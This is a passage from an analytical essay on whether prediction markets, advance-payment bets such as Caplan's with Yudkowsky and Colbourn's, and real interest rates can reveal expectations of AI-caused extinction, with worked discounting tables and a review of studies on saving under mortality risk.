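Take a trader who is certain that humanity will survive. The No share will pay a dollar in four years, and a dollar in four years is worth

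1 ÷ 1.04⁴ = 85.5 cents

today. This trader won't pay more than that for No. Because the two shares together cost a dollar, buying No at 85.5 cents is the same as selling Yes at 14.5 cents, so the most confident sceptic in the world will not sell Yes for less. On the other side, a buyer who expects extinction to leave no usable payout bids nothing for Yes, whether their credence is 1% or 90%. Nobody with a purely financial motive wants to trade at any price between zero and about 15 cents. One enthusiast with a few dollars can set the price anywhere in that band.

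Many sites also show the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer as "the probability". With a bid of zero and an offer of 14.5 cents, such a site would show a 7% chance of extinction even if every trader were sure of survival.

The 85.5-cent limit also applies to people who are not sceptics. Someone who thinks extinction is 60% likely but still puts some savings in bonds holds an asset that pays only if people survive, and the No share pays in exactly the same futures. Like the sceptic, this person should prefer No to the bond whenever No costs less than 85.5 cents. Beliefs about extinction don't affect either side of the market, as long as everyone trades for money.

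The trader's credence does matter in a survivable disaster. Suppose the exchange still pays and a dollar keeps its normal worth, so w is 1. Yes is then worth 85.5 cents times the trader's credence, and No is worth 85.5 cents times one minus that credence.

| Price of Yes | Yes is worth buying if credence is above | No is worth buying if credence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 11.7% | (never) |
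| 15 cents | 17.5% | 0.6% |
| 20 cents | 23.4% | 6.4% |
| 30 cents | 35.1% | 18.1% |
| 50 cents | 58.5% | 41.5% |

At every price the two limits are 17 percentage points apart, which is the interest a dollar would have earned over the four years. People whose credences differ by less than this have no reason to trade with each other, so a contract can go untraded even when their credences differ by a factor of three. At 10 cents nobody would sell Yes, and the price shows at most that few people put the probability of disaster above 12%. If w is not 1, the limits apply to credences that the value of money has already distorted, as the earlier sections describe.

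### Interest and fees

If the exchange invests the dollar it holds and passes the interest on to the winner, a certain No share is worth 92.5 cents at 2% a year, and the band shrinks from 14.5 cents to 7.5. At 3% it shrinks to 3.8 cents, and at 4% it disappears. This is an improvement for a survivable disaster, because the two limits in the table then meet at the price.

Paying interest achieves much less for extinction contracts. With the full 4%, No is worth a dollar to anyone who saves and buyers of Yes still bid nothing, so the price settles near zero whatever people believe. Without interest, the price could be anything up to 15 cents. A price near zero is less likely to alarm a reader, but it is no more informative.

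A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests a version of the same remedy for play money. Users would receive a fixed monthly allowance and could bet their future allowances, with an exchange rate between present and future money. If 10 units today were worth 100 in 2050, a 100-unit bet on an event in 2050 would tie up only 10 units today.

Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices widen the band again. A fee of two cents on each winning share cuts the value of a No share that is certain to win from 85.5 to 83.8 cents. In November 2026, a trader on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* could buy Yes on a valuation below $1.25 trillion for 2.4 cents, or No for 99.4 cents. Buying both cost $1.018 and would pay a dollar. Since buying No at 99.4 cents amounts to selling Yes at 0.6, the advertised probability of 1.5% was the midpoint between 0.6 and 2.4. If the contract ran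 to its last possible date, thirteen months later, and No won, the buyer of No would earn 0.6 cents, while the same money at 4% interest would earn more than 4 cents.

The same arithmetic applies to Dillard's contract. A No share there cost about 86 mana in June 2026 and would pay 100 in 2100, a return of 0.2% a year. scrooge mcduck, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, observes that traders can get better returns elsewhere on Manifold, so these contracts appeal to neither side. At 4% a year, a dollar guaranteed in 2100 is worth only 6 cents today, so in a real-money version without interest the uninformative band would run from zero to 94 cents. Manifold's traders still hold the price at 14%, which suggests that most of them are expressing an opinion rather than seeking a return. A comment on Kendiukhov's list of such contracts in *AI Doom Markets* calls them "mana-weighted polls".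 How informative a poll is depends on who answered it, and the people who answered these were Manifold users with mana to spare and an interest in AI risk.

### Low prices and thin trading

Racetrack bettors tend to pay too much for horses with little chance of winning, a pattern called long-shot bias. Some enjoy a small chance of a large prize, and some treat a chance of one in a thousand as if it were one in a hundred. In a liquid market, sceptics would bet against them until the price fell. Fees and the cost of locking up money remove much of the reason to make that bet. The profit on a 98-cent No share is two cents at best, which is less than the interest the money could have earned if the contract runs for more than about six months. A contract on a survivable catastrophe that people think has a 1% chance could therefore trade at 3% or 5% for years.

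Traders' average belief can also differ widely from a low price without any bias. In Manski's model of traders with fixed budgets, a price of 5 cents is compatible with an average credence from 0.25% to nearly 10%.

Low-priced contracts can also be underpriced. Asterisk describes a series of weekly contracts on Covid cases that Kalshi opened in 2021, which averaged about $8,000 in trading each. One was on whether German cases would pass 35,000 in a week at the end of that December. A week before the Omicron variant hit, it was priced at 3%, and it resolved to Yes.

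Asterisk studied thousands of contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026 and found that higher trading volume went with greater accuracy in those that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. In shorter contracts, volume made no statistically significant difference. Contracts on AI catastrophe last for years or decades, so volume should matter for them, but most have very little. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) reports that CFTC-registered exchanges handled more than $25 billion in 2025. Asterisk found dozens of contracts about AI on Kalshi and Polymarket, with $25 million traded, on questions such as which company will have the top model on a given date.

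On Manifold, the prices of some catastrophe contracts come from only a few traders. Prices in *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* implied a 78% chance that this would happen before 2100, after eight people had traded a total of 338 mana. Lock-up raises this figure, because a trader who bets on an early date may collect in a few years, while one who bets on "Never" has to wait until 2100.

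Comparing related contracts is an easy way to check whether anyone is correcting the prices. Extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction caused by AI, but the creator of the 2030 extinction contract noticed that it was priced lower than a Manifold contract on AI wiping out humanity. They blamed the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than the general one that includes it, and added that the usual incentives for accuracy are reversed on questions like these. In a real-money market on elections, traders would soon close such a gap, since buying the cheaper contract and selling the more expensive one would be a nearly riskless profit.

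### What people will later agree on

A deeper objection is that a prediction market only forecasts what people will later agree happened. A trader who buys a contract at 20 cents because they foresee something others don't is counting on everyone else to agree once the event has happened and the contract pays. This is why nobody can run a market directly on whether a drug works, only on what a particular trial will report. A price near zero for extinction by 2030 is therefore a forecast that people in 2030 will not all agree that humanity is extinct. That forecast is certain to be right, because either people will still be alive or nobody will be left to agree on anything.

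Traders can sell a contract before it resolves, however. Someone who buys Yes at 14 cents can sell at 30 if alarm about AI spreads, and spend the profit while there is still time. So Yes can have value even to someone who expects no payout, and a rising price can reflect a correct forecast that other people will become worried. But that value depends on finding a later buyer. The last buyer before an extinction pays for a dollar that nobody will collect, and a buyer who understands this has no reason to bid. If all traders reason this way, the price falls to zero at every earlier date too. The price stays above zero because some buyers want to express an opinion, or expect to sell later to people who do.

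Traders may also be unable to profit this way because others recognize the danger too late. Astronomers can track an asteroid, and most of the world might accept their calculations months before impact. An AI system that had escaped control might give no such notice. Even if a few traders foresaw the catastrophe two years ahead, they would profit only if most others came to agree while there was still time to trade.

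Defenders of such markets can reply that traders can still correct a Yes price that is too high. People who are sure that humanity will survive can profit by buying No, so if the Yes price stays high, there must be few such people or they must be unwilling to bet. On a four-year contract without interest, a Yes price of 30 cents would let them buy No at 70 cents and earn 9.3% a year. If they passed that up, it would be reasonable to question how sure they were.

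For a survivable disaster this is a good reply. Sceptics who sell Yes at 30 cents lose 70 cents if they are wrong, and a price that stays there for years is some evidence that few people with money put the risk below 18%. For extinction, people who expect the worst can make the same trade, because a No share fails only in futures where their other savings are worthless too. A price of 30 cents would mean that traders had overlooked a good investment or didn't trust the exchange to pay, and it would not be evidence of how likely they thought extinction was. Election and weather markets take money from overconfident traders, but sceptics who sell Yes on extinction never lose a dollar they could have spent, however wrong they are. One suggestion in the comments on Overcoming Bias is to restore that penalty by betting on near misses. The objection there is that some AI scenarios have no near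 misses, and that even where they exist, the market would not measure how many more things had to go wrong.

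## Betting with payment in advance

Someone who buys a contract on extinction pays today and could collect only when money is useless. Reversing the order of the payments avoids this problem. The person who doubts the catastrophe pays a sum now, which the person who fears it can spend while there is still time. If the world survives to an agreed date, the worried person pays back more. In a 2012 post on the economics blog Econlib, Garett Jones called this arrangement an "uninsurance policy", because the worried person collects the premium up front and pays out only if things turn out fine.

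### The bets so far

Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans are living on the Earth's surface. If either man dies before that date, his heirs take over his side of the bet.

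Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, took the worried side in three later bets. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI at Colbourn's request. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn will pay €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for the rise in US consumer prices since April 2024. In March 2025 Bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch. In return Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, each payable only if more than a billion people are alive at the time. Caplan took the other side of the latest bet, which he announced on his blog, *Bet On It*, on 21 April 2026. He paid Colbourn $250 and is due $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world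 has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, points out that he now doubles his money in under four years, although anyone who fears AI should think he is more likely to lose than in 2017.

### The credence at which the bet pays

Let the advance be A and the repayment R, both in today's money, with T years between them. The worried person has a credence p that humanity will be extinct before the repayment is due. Let r be the yearly interest, after inflation, that would just compensate them for waiting if survival were certain. Having A now is then worth as much to them as having A × (1 + r)ᵀ at the due date, and they expect to repay (1 − p) × R. They gain if

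(1 − p) × R < A × (1 + r)ᵀ,

so their credence must be above

1 − A × (1 + r)ᵀ ÷ R.

In the 2017 bet, the money doubles in 13 years, a return of 5.5% a year. At an r of 2%, $100 grows to $129 by 2030, so the break-even credence in extinction is 1 − 129 ÷ 200, or about 35%. Someone with a lower credence would expect to lose by taking Yudkowsky's side. The table repeats the calculation for the other bets. For Bruce's two payments, it shows the credence in extinction by January 2028, assuming the same risk every year.

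| Bet | Years to repayment | Interest rate, after inflation | Credence needed if r is 2% | If r is 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 | 5.5% | 35% | any |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 | 21% | 46% | 36% |
| Bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | 1.3 and 2.8 | 21% | 38% | 29% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 3.7 | 21% | 46% | 36% |

An impatient person can gain from being paid in advance with a lower credence in extinction. Someone who discounts the future at 7% a year gains from the upfront payment in the 2017 bet even if they are sure that humanity will survive, because to them it is a cheap loan.

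Colbourn told Grilo that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, was at most five years away and had a 90% chance of leading to doom. In the discussion of the bet, he put the chance of not having to repay at about 50%, a little above the 46% he needed. By January 2026 he was stressing a 10% chance of AGI that year (Colbourn 2026, *AI Risk timelines*). If the chance stayed at 10% every year and extinction followed immediately in nine cases out of ten, the risk by 2030 would be about 30%, too low for the bet he accepted in April to pay at either rate in the table. He may well expect the risk to rise each year, or he may have had other reasons to bet.

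The formula also treats a dollar as worth the same in every future that people survive. Suppose that in 2017 someone gave extinction by 2030 a 40% chance and a survivable disaster a 20% chance, with a dollar worth three times as much in the disaster. The expected cost of repaying is then 200 × (0.4 + 0.2 × 3), or $200 in normal dollars. That is more than $129, so this person should refuse even though their credence in extinction is above 35%. Someone who gives extinction only a 10% chance and abundance a 60% chance, with a dollar worth a fifth as much in abundance, faces an expected cost of $84 and should accept. Bruce's threshold of a billion people partly deals with this, because Colbourn would not have to repay after the worst disasters that some people survive.

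### An ordinary loan does the same

In the comments under Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner saw little difference between the bet and a mortgage, which the borrower also wouldn't have to repay if the world ended. He thought that without the public debate, the bet was just a loan.

The formula above compares the bet with doing nothing, but the worried person has other ways to get money early. Suppose a bank would lend Yudkowsky $100 at 4% after inflation. He would owe $167 in 2030, and only if the world survived, because a bank cannot collect after extinction either. His expected repayment is (1 − p) × 167 to the bank or (1 − p) × 200 to Caplan, so the bank is cheaper whether p is 1% or 99%. Similarly, someone who takes $100 out of a bond that pays 2% gives up $129 in 2030 if they live, and nothing if they don't. So a person who can borrow or draw on savings at less than 5.5%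 should turn the 2017 bet down whatever they believe about AI. A person who can't should compare the bet's cost with that of their next best source of cash, such as a credit card.

The doubter's estimate of the chance of extinction also doesn't affect whether the bet is worth taking, just as it didn't for people who buy No shares on extinction. Grilo keeps his own investments in a share fund that he expects to return 5% a year after inflation, or about 20% over the period. The bet doubles his money if he is repaid, so he calculated that he needed a 60% chance of repayment, and he expected 90%. The share fund would also be worthless after extinction, so he needs that 60% chance only in futures that people survive. Even someone who is worried about AI can therefore take the doubter's side, and one such commenter offered to bet against Colbourn. Caplan similarly said he would have given Yudkowsky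 the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect after any of them.

Caplan describes the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. That is a fair description of his side, although he could also lose if Yudkowsky doesn't pay.

Grilo has a good answer to the loan objection. A worried person who refuses a bet because a bank loan is cheaper should keep borrowing from the bank until its terms are as bad as the bet's, at which point both are worth using. The bet still fails as a measure of credence, but we might learn something from a person's borrowing and saving as a whole. Attempts to infer extinction risk from interest rates across an economy rely on the same idea.

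### Setting the repayment aside

The obvious way to assure the lender of repayment is for the worried person to lock up the money at the start, but this cancels the whole benefit of being paid in advance. To be sure of $200 in 2030 at 2% interest, Yudkowsky would have had to put away $155 in 2017. After receiving $100, he would have had $55 less to spend before 2030, leaving him worse off whether or not the world ended. For Colbourn's 2026 bet, the sum to lock up is $465 against an advance of $250. According to commenters on Grilo's post, Yudkowsky has pressed this objection on Colbourn, and one of them added that Colbourn would do better to give PauseAI the money directly.

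Payment in advance helps the worried person only if they spend money that they may need for the repayment, which is what the doubter fears. The risk is greater when the worried person is sincere, because someone who truly expects the end has little reason to keep anything back. A commenter under Caplan's 2017 post suspected that Yudkowsky's credit risk was related to how firmly he held his views. Another commenter told Colbourn that someone who believed the world was almost certainly doomed, and thought money could still help to save it, would be crazy not to spend the repayment money and deal with the damage to their reputation later. Colbourn replied that burning the commons for short-term gain is what got people into this mess. Bets on a moratorium avoid this problem because they pay out in futures the worried person expects to live through.

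In Jones's example, a doubter lends $1 and gets back $2 after 12 years if the borrower offers collateral, or perhaps $4 if not. Those are yearly rates of about 6% and 12%. The difference comes from how much the doubter trusts the borrower to repay, and has nothing to do with the chance that the world ends.

The best collateral is something its owner can keep using. A commenter under the Econlib post notes that someone who mortgages a house has both the house and the money until the apocalypse. Colbourn considered pledging a house but heard, secondhand from a lawyer, that a court would probably not enforce the contract. He also considered leaving money with a third party, which both sides would have to trust, and using automatic cryptocurrency contracts, which need far more collateral than the debt in case the price falls. He prefers to offer his public reputation as security, though he accepts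 that strangers can't be expected to take his word for it. Bruce's agreement is a conditional gift, and Bruce published a legal template for it because enforceability seemed to be the obstacle to such deals.

### What the bettors wanted

Both of Caplan's counterparties had reasons to bet that had little to do with the formula. Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his. In the comments under Caplan's post, Yudkowsky explains that he wanted to exploit Caplan's winning record by getting him to bet that the world would survive. He adds that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". The terms also required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky would much rather lose. The bet was a half-serious joke, so it is a poor basis for attributing a 35% credence to Yudkowsky.

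Colbourn meant his bets more seriously, and Grilo's account of the 2024 bet shows that a single bet can have many motives. Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Colbourn could do strictly better by borrowing €10,000, giving it to PauseAI and paying back about €15,000. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%. Even at 15%, he would owe €16,700 at the end of the period, compared with about €22,300 to Grilo under the bet if inflation were 3%. The loan would therefore be cheaper, though the lender could seize his collateral if cryptocurrency prices fell.

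Colbourn gave other reasons for the bet, mainly publicity. He wanted to show that he meant what he said, and he hoped the interest would persuade others to take the risk seriously. He also thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 would do more than twice as much good as the same money in 2028, and he expected his start-up and cryptocurrency investments to more than double over the period if people survived. In that case, the bet would pay off even if there were no risk of extinction, because it let him fund PauseAI without selling those investments. One critic in the discussion thought it slightly harmful to present a bet as a test of beliefs when one side mainly wants publicity, because observers can then no longer learn much from bets. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money on it.

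Caplan argues that such bets are easy to arrange, and that people who won't make them, or who don't borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, can't really believe what they say. He reports that nobody but Colbourn had tried to make the same bet with him since 2017. But Colbourn has said he would bet up to $250,000, selling his rental house if he had to, and several people offered to bet against him, one for up to six figures. The obstacle was guaranteeing repayment. Colbourn would also rather bet with someone who wants AI to go faster than with people who already take the risk seriously, since that would make his point better. For him at least, the small stakes reflect the difficulty of enforcing the contract more than a lack of conviction.

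### Planning for the worlds that survive

The second part of Caplan's case is harder to answer. He argues that people who fear AI would obviously borrow if they believed what they say. A common reply is that nobody will need savings if humanity dies out, so it makes sense to plan for the futures in which it doesn't. Card players use the same reasoning when they are losing and assume that the next card will be the one they need, because otherwise nothing they do matters.

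The rule ignores the years before the end, when people can still enjoy what they spend. How much this matters depends on how likely they think the end is and how long they have. For example, a person with logarithmic utility has $2 million to spread over 40 years, earns no interest and normally spends $50,000 a year. Once they learn that everyone may die in four years, their best plan is to spend more during those years and less afterwards if they survive.

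| Credence in extinction after four years | Yearly spending before | Yearly spending after, if alive | Gain from replanning, as a rise in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $55,000 | $49,000 | about 0.05% |
| 50% | $91,000 | $45,000 | 3% |
| 90% | $263,000 | $26,000 | 77% |

Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance would change their spending very little under the ideal plan and gain almost nothing from it, so contributing to a pension as usual is consistent with that belief. At 50% the ideal plan is dramatically different from normal behavior, but following it is worth no more than a 3% rise in spending. A modest dislike of debt, or of being poorer for 36 years, would outweigh that. With only a month's warning, the best plan at 50% would be to spend about $4,000 extra. Caplan's argument does have force at 90%, where someone who carries on as normal gives up a great deal.

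These figures leave out the social consequences. Anyone trying to persuade officials or donors that AI is dangerous will find it harder after spending their whole pension on travel. The figures also leave out uses of money other than pleasure. A worried person may think, as Colbourn does, that money is best spent on lowering the risk, and Caplan would then see them donating instead of going into debt.

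### How people spend when they expect to die

People who learn that they are seriously ill face a smaller version of the same choice, and most don't go on a spending spree. Kvaerner (2016) linked cancer diagnoses to wealth records for every citizen of Norway, where the state pays for treatment, so a diagnosis shortens expected life without bringing large bills. Couples tended to save more after a diagnosis, which he takes as strong evidence that people want to provide for a surviving spouse. Single people drew down their wealth.

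*Dying and Dissaving* (Fernström, 2018) found that young, rich and healthy people in Sweden ran down their savings when their chance of survival fell. Old, poor and unhealthy people did not, and neither did parents. Being able to afford the extra spending mattered a good deal. *Monthly spending dynamics of the elderly following a health shock* found that households in Singapore cut their non-health spending after a major illness, most of all on leisure. Illness makes leisure harder to enjoy, so this result is weak evidence about how healthy people who expect the world to end would spend.

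Some of the wealth that dying people part with goes to their families. Suari-Andreu and van Lent (2025) found that Dutch people became more likely to give money to other households in the years after a serious health problem, partly to avoid inheritance tax. Suari-Andreu, van Ooijen and colleagues (2018) found that Dutch people who had been terminally ill for more than ten years had lower financial wealth at death. In the United States, according to Kopczuk's *Bequest and Tax Planning*, people hold on to their wealth until they are terminally ill, even though giving it away sooner would save tax, which suggests that they value having it.

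This evidence weakens Caplan's inference, since people who undoubtedly believe their doctors also don't borrow and splurge. But much of their restraint comes from concern for spouses and children who will outlive them, which wouldn't apply to people expecting extinction. Habit and the wish to feel secure would still limit their spending. The evidence on Norwegian singles and young, rich Swedes suggests that people with no heirs to consider and money to spare would spend more.

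The closest test involved followers of Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster who had announced that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011. They believed that money would be worthless from then on. In the weeks before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered 23 of them a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012). They offered the same choice to 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Judgment Day but set no date for it. Each person stated the smallest later sum they would accept instead of the $5, under a method that made it best to answer truthfully.

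Half the Adventists would give up $5 now for $7 or less later. All but one of Camping's followers preferred $5 now to $500 later, and the exception would wait for $200. For someone who cares only about the average payment, turning down $500 implies a credence of about 99% in the prophecy, even if they are as impatient as a typical Adventist. Raising the chance that the choice would count for real money from 6% to 50% made no significant difference. The choices were private, so Camping's followers had no audience to impress. However, about half of the people approached declined to take part after reading the consent form.

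This design avoids most of the trouble with the AI bets. The researchers paid whichever sum the person chose, so nobody had to repay anything, and $5 is too little to be worth borrowing from a bank. A comparison group showed how much of the preference for early money was ordinary impatience. The design worked because Camping's followers were certain. A 5% credence would raise the sum a typical Adventist demands only from $7 to about $7.37, and the sums that Adventists demanded, which averaged about $20, varied by far more than that.

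## Reading extinction risk from interest rates

Camping's followers turned down $500 payable in four weeks because they expected to have no use for it. In effect, they demanded an enormous interest rate. Interest is what people earn for waiting, and people who doubt they will be alive need a bigger reward to wait. If enough savers came to doubt they would survive, governments would have to offer higher rates to borrow from them, so the rates on long-term government bonds may contain information about the risk of extinction.

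Inferring extinction risk from interest rates requires no payout after the catastrophe, because a saver who expects extinction can spend the money today. A saver's choice between a bond and a holiday this summer reveals something about how likely they think extinction is, since only the bond's value depends on their survival. The choice between a bond and a No share doesn't reveal this, because both pay off only if the saver survives.

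### What goes into a real interest rate

Like any investor, a saver goes on lending at a real (after-inflation) rate r until a dollar spent today is worth as much to them as 1 + r dollars next year. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today for three reasons:

- The saver is impatient and would rather have things sooner. Call the yearly rate of impatience ρ.
- The saver may not be alive. The hazard rate h is the probability per year that extinction happens, given that it hasn't happened yet.
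- The saver expects to be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less. If consumption grows by g a year, a dollar's worth falls by γ × g, where γ is the saver's risk aversion. At a γ of 1, someone who becomes 2% richer values a dollar about 2% less.

Uncertainty about growth, by contrast, lowers interest rates. Take a saver with a γ of 2 whose consumption is equally likely to rise or fall by 20%. A dollar is worth 0.69 times as much to the saver after a rise and 1.56 times as much after a fall, for an average of 1.13. A dollar next year is therefore worth 13% more than if consumption were sure to stay the same, so the saver puts more aside and accepts a lower rate. Economists call this precautionary saving.

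For growth that follows a bell curve with variance v, the pieces combine into

r = ρ + h + γ × g − ½ × γ² × v.

The hazard rate enters this formula the same way impatience does. When γ is 1, it also has the same effect as growth. The table starts from values that Chow and colleagues used and leaves out the precautionary term.

| | Impatience | Hazard rate | Growth | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
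| Starting point | 1% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Extinction becomes likelier | 1% | 2% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Growth speeds up | 1% | 0% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| People become more impatient | 3% | 0% | 1.8% | 4.8% |

The 4.8% rate could mean that savers expect to die, expect to be rich or have become less patient, and nobody can tell which from the rate alone. Estimates of impatience from other prices, such as those of stock options, don't resolve this because they would include the hazard rate too. Greater uncertainty could also cancel the whole rise in the rate. If γ is 2, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in annual growth lowers the rate by two points. Fear of a survivable disaster lowers safe rates for the same reason.

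A hazard of two percentage points a year is also a large risk, equivalent to an 18% chance of extinction within ten years and a 45% chance within thirty. We can also work backwards from a given probability of extinction over some period to how much it should add to the interest rate on a bond of that length.

| Savers' credence in extinction before the bond pays | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
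|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

The 30-year real interest rate in the United States rose by two percentage points in 2022, from −0.4% to 1.6%, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Among movements of that size, it would be hard to detect the effect of savers believing there was a 10% chance of extinction within thirty years, though the effect of a 90% chance would be clear if most savers believed it.

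### What low rates appeared to rule out

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish based their argument on this formula in a January 2023 forum post. They considered two versions of transformative AI. In one, AI stays under control and growth rises to 30% a year, which would take the real rate to 31% if γ is 1 and impatience is 1%. In the other, AI causes extinction. Both push rates up, which makes rates more useful than share prices. Extinction would lower share prices, but fast growth could move them either way because it raises both profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

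Chow and colleagues calculated how high interest rates should be using forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated when computers would have enough power for transformative AI. They smoothed her forecasts into an annual chance of transformative AI of 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052, and assumed that it would cause extinction in 15% of cases. On these assumptions, the 30-year real rate should have been 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI. The actual rate was 1.6%. With a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, the 30-year rate should have been 6.5 points higher than without it, and with a 50% chance within five years, 13 points higher.

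The 15% made almost no difference. When Chow and colleagues changed it to zero, the predicted rate was 5.8%, and when they changed it to 100%, it was 6.3%. This is because a saver whose income grows by 30% a year is nearly fourteen times richer after a decade, so a dollar saved is worth about a fourteenth as much to them. That reduces the value of a long-term bond to the saver nearly as much as death would. Interest rates might therefore show that savers expect something enormous, but not whether they expect it to kill them.

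According to the post, rates are low either because markets correctly expect transformative AI to be decades away, or because markets are wrong, in which case anyone who knows better can profit by borrowing or by betting that rates will rise.

### Evidence from growth and from individual deaths

The argument works only if interest rates respond to both expected growth and expected death. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested whether rates respond to expected growth. Economists had usually estimated real rates by subtracting a guess at future inflation, based on past inflation, from the rates on ordinary bonds. Chow and colleagues instead used government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. To cover more countries, they also subtracted professional forecasters' expected inflation, from surveys in 89 countries, from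 ordinary bond rates. They adjusted both measures for the estimated risk of government default.

An extra point of expected consumption growth over ten years was associated with a real rate 0.65 points higher for inflation-linked bonds and 0.19 points higher for ordinary bonds. Comparing changes in growth forecasts with changes in rates gave only positive estimates, averaging 0.53. These figures are estimates of γ in the formula. But changes in expected growth never explained more than a tenth of the variation in rates, and the data come from countries where growth forecasts moved by a few points at most, so they can't show how savers would react to a forecast of 30%.

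By 2025 the paper was circulating as *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, and the latest version dates from June 2026. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, summarise its main evidence as a positive relationship across countries between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth. Earlier studies, using shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had often found a weak or negative relationship.

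The link between interest rates and extinction risk has much less support. Chow and colleagues found practically no studies of it, so they turned to evidence on people whose own chances of survival had changed. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. They don't fit well with the finding that Norwegian couples saved more after a cancer diagnosis, though those patients had a spouse to provide for.

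In two cases, the prospect of AI-driven growth would not raise interest rates, but the prospect of extinction still would. The first is if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, because growth that lifts everybody then doesn't make a dollar less valuable. The second is if new products keep money valuable however rich people become. A billionaire in 1900, for example, could not buy antibiotics. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that economic growth is not really one thing.

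### What the present rate allows

On 31 March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. He thought central banks fighting inflation had probably caused the rise since the pandemic, and that borrowing by AI companies was probably adding to it. Meta had just sold about $27 billion of bonds. He still saw no sign that markets expected growth of 30% within the next 20 or 30 years, but he accepted that growth of 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates.

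The same caution applies to extinction. The next table shows how much of the 2.75% could be extinction hazard, assuming growth of 1.8% and no precautionary saving.

| Impatience | Risk aversion | Left over for hazard | Chance of extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | none | 0% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.85 points | 23% |
| 0% | 1 | 0.95 points | 25% |
| 0% | 0.5 | 1.85 points | 43% |

A risk aversion of 0.5 is close to the average that Chow and colleagues found in their comparison of changes, though it may look low. If precautionary saving lowers the rate by one percentage point, the last figure rises to 57%. So the level of interest rates is consistent with anything from no risk to a risk larger than most people who worry about AI would claim for the next thirty years. It does count against savers in general thinking extinction is 50% likely within ten years, since that belief would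 add about seven points to the ten-year rate.

### Who would push the rate up

Even this limited conclusion is about what savers believe, and they may never have thought about the question. Market prices often reflect more knowledge than the average participant has, because a few better-informed people can profit by trading until the price is right. The main objection to Chow and colleagues is that this correction doesn't work for extinction.

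A trader who foresees extinction can bet on higher rates by borrowing long-term bonds and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. As with resold Yes shares, this is a bet that other people will become alarmed while there is still time to spend the profit. A trader who is wrong may lose money and perhaps a job. The trader also can't spend the proceeds of the sale in the meantime, because the broker keeps them as security.

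Foresighted people can also raise interest rates by saving less, but it would take a lot of them to matter. The person described earlier, with $2 million and a 50% credence in extinction after four years, did best by spending $91,000 a year instead of $50,000. A million such people would together spend an extra $41 billion a year. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government debt when the 2023 post appeared, so the extra spending would equal about a quarter of one percent of that each year. Pension funds and insurers hold bonds to meet promises to their customers, so a fund manager who privately expects extinction would still have to provide for retirements in 2050.

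Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that it requires believing both that AI will take over so suddenly that markets never react and that the usual pressures toward correct prices are weak. Someone who expects rates to rise even a little before AI takes over has a strong reason to trade. A fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points, and Chow and colleagues estimate that betting against US government debt could earn more than $1 trillion.

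They also pointed out that borrowing, unlike trading, pays off even if nobody else ever changes their mind. In their example, a person who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction next year should keep borrowing until the real rate reaches 100%.

The reply about borrowing is right that a worried person should want to borrow, but lenders are an obstacle, as they were for Colbourn. The reply about trading is better, because many scenarios for transformative AI include years in which growth speeds up, companies borrow heavily and governments become alarmed. Rates would probably rise during those years, and a trader who expects this can profit before any catastrophe. Low rates are therefore fairly good evidence that investors don't expect a visible, gradual transformation soon. They are much weaker evidence against an extinction that comes without warning, because then only a broad change in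 how much people save would raise rates.

### Bond yields around the release of new models

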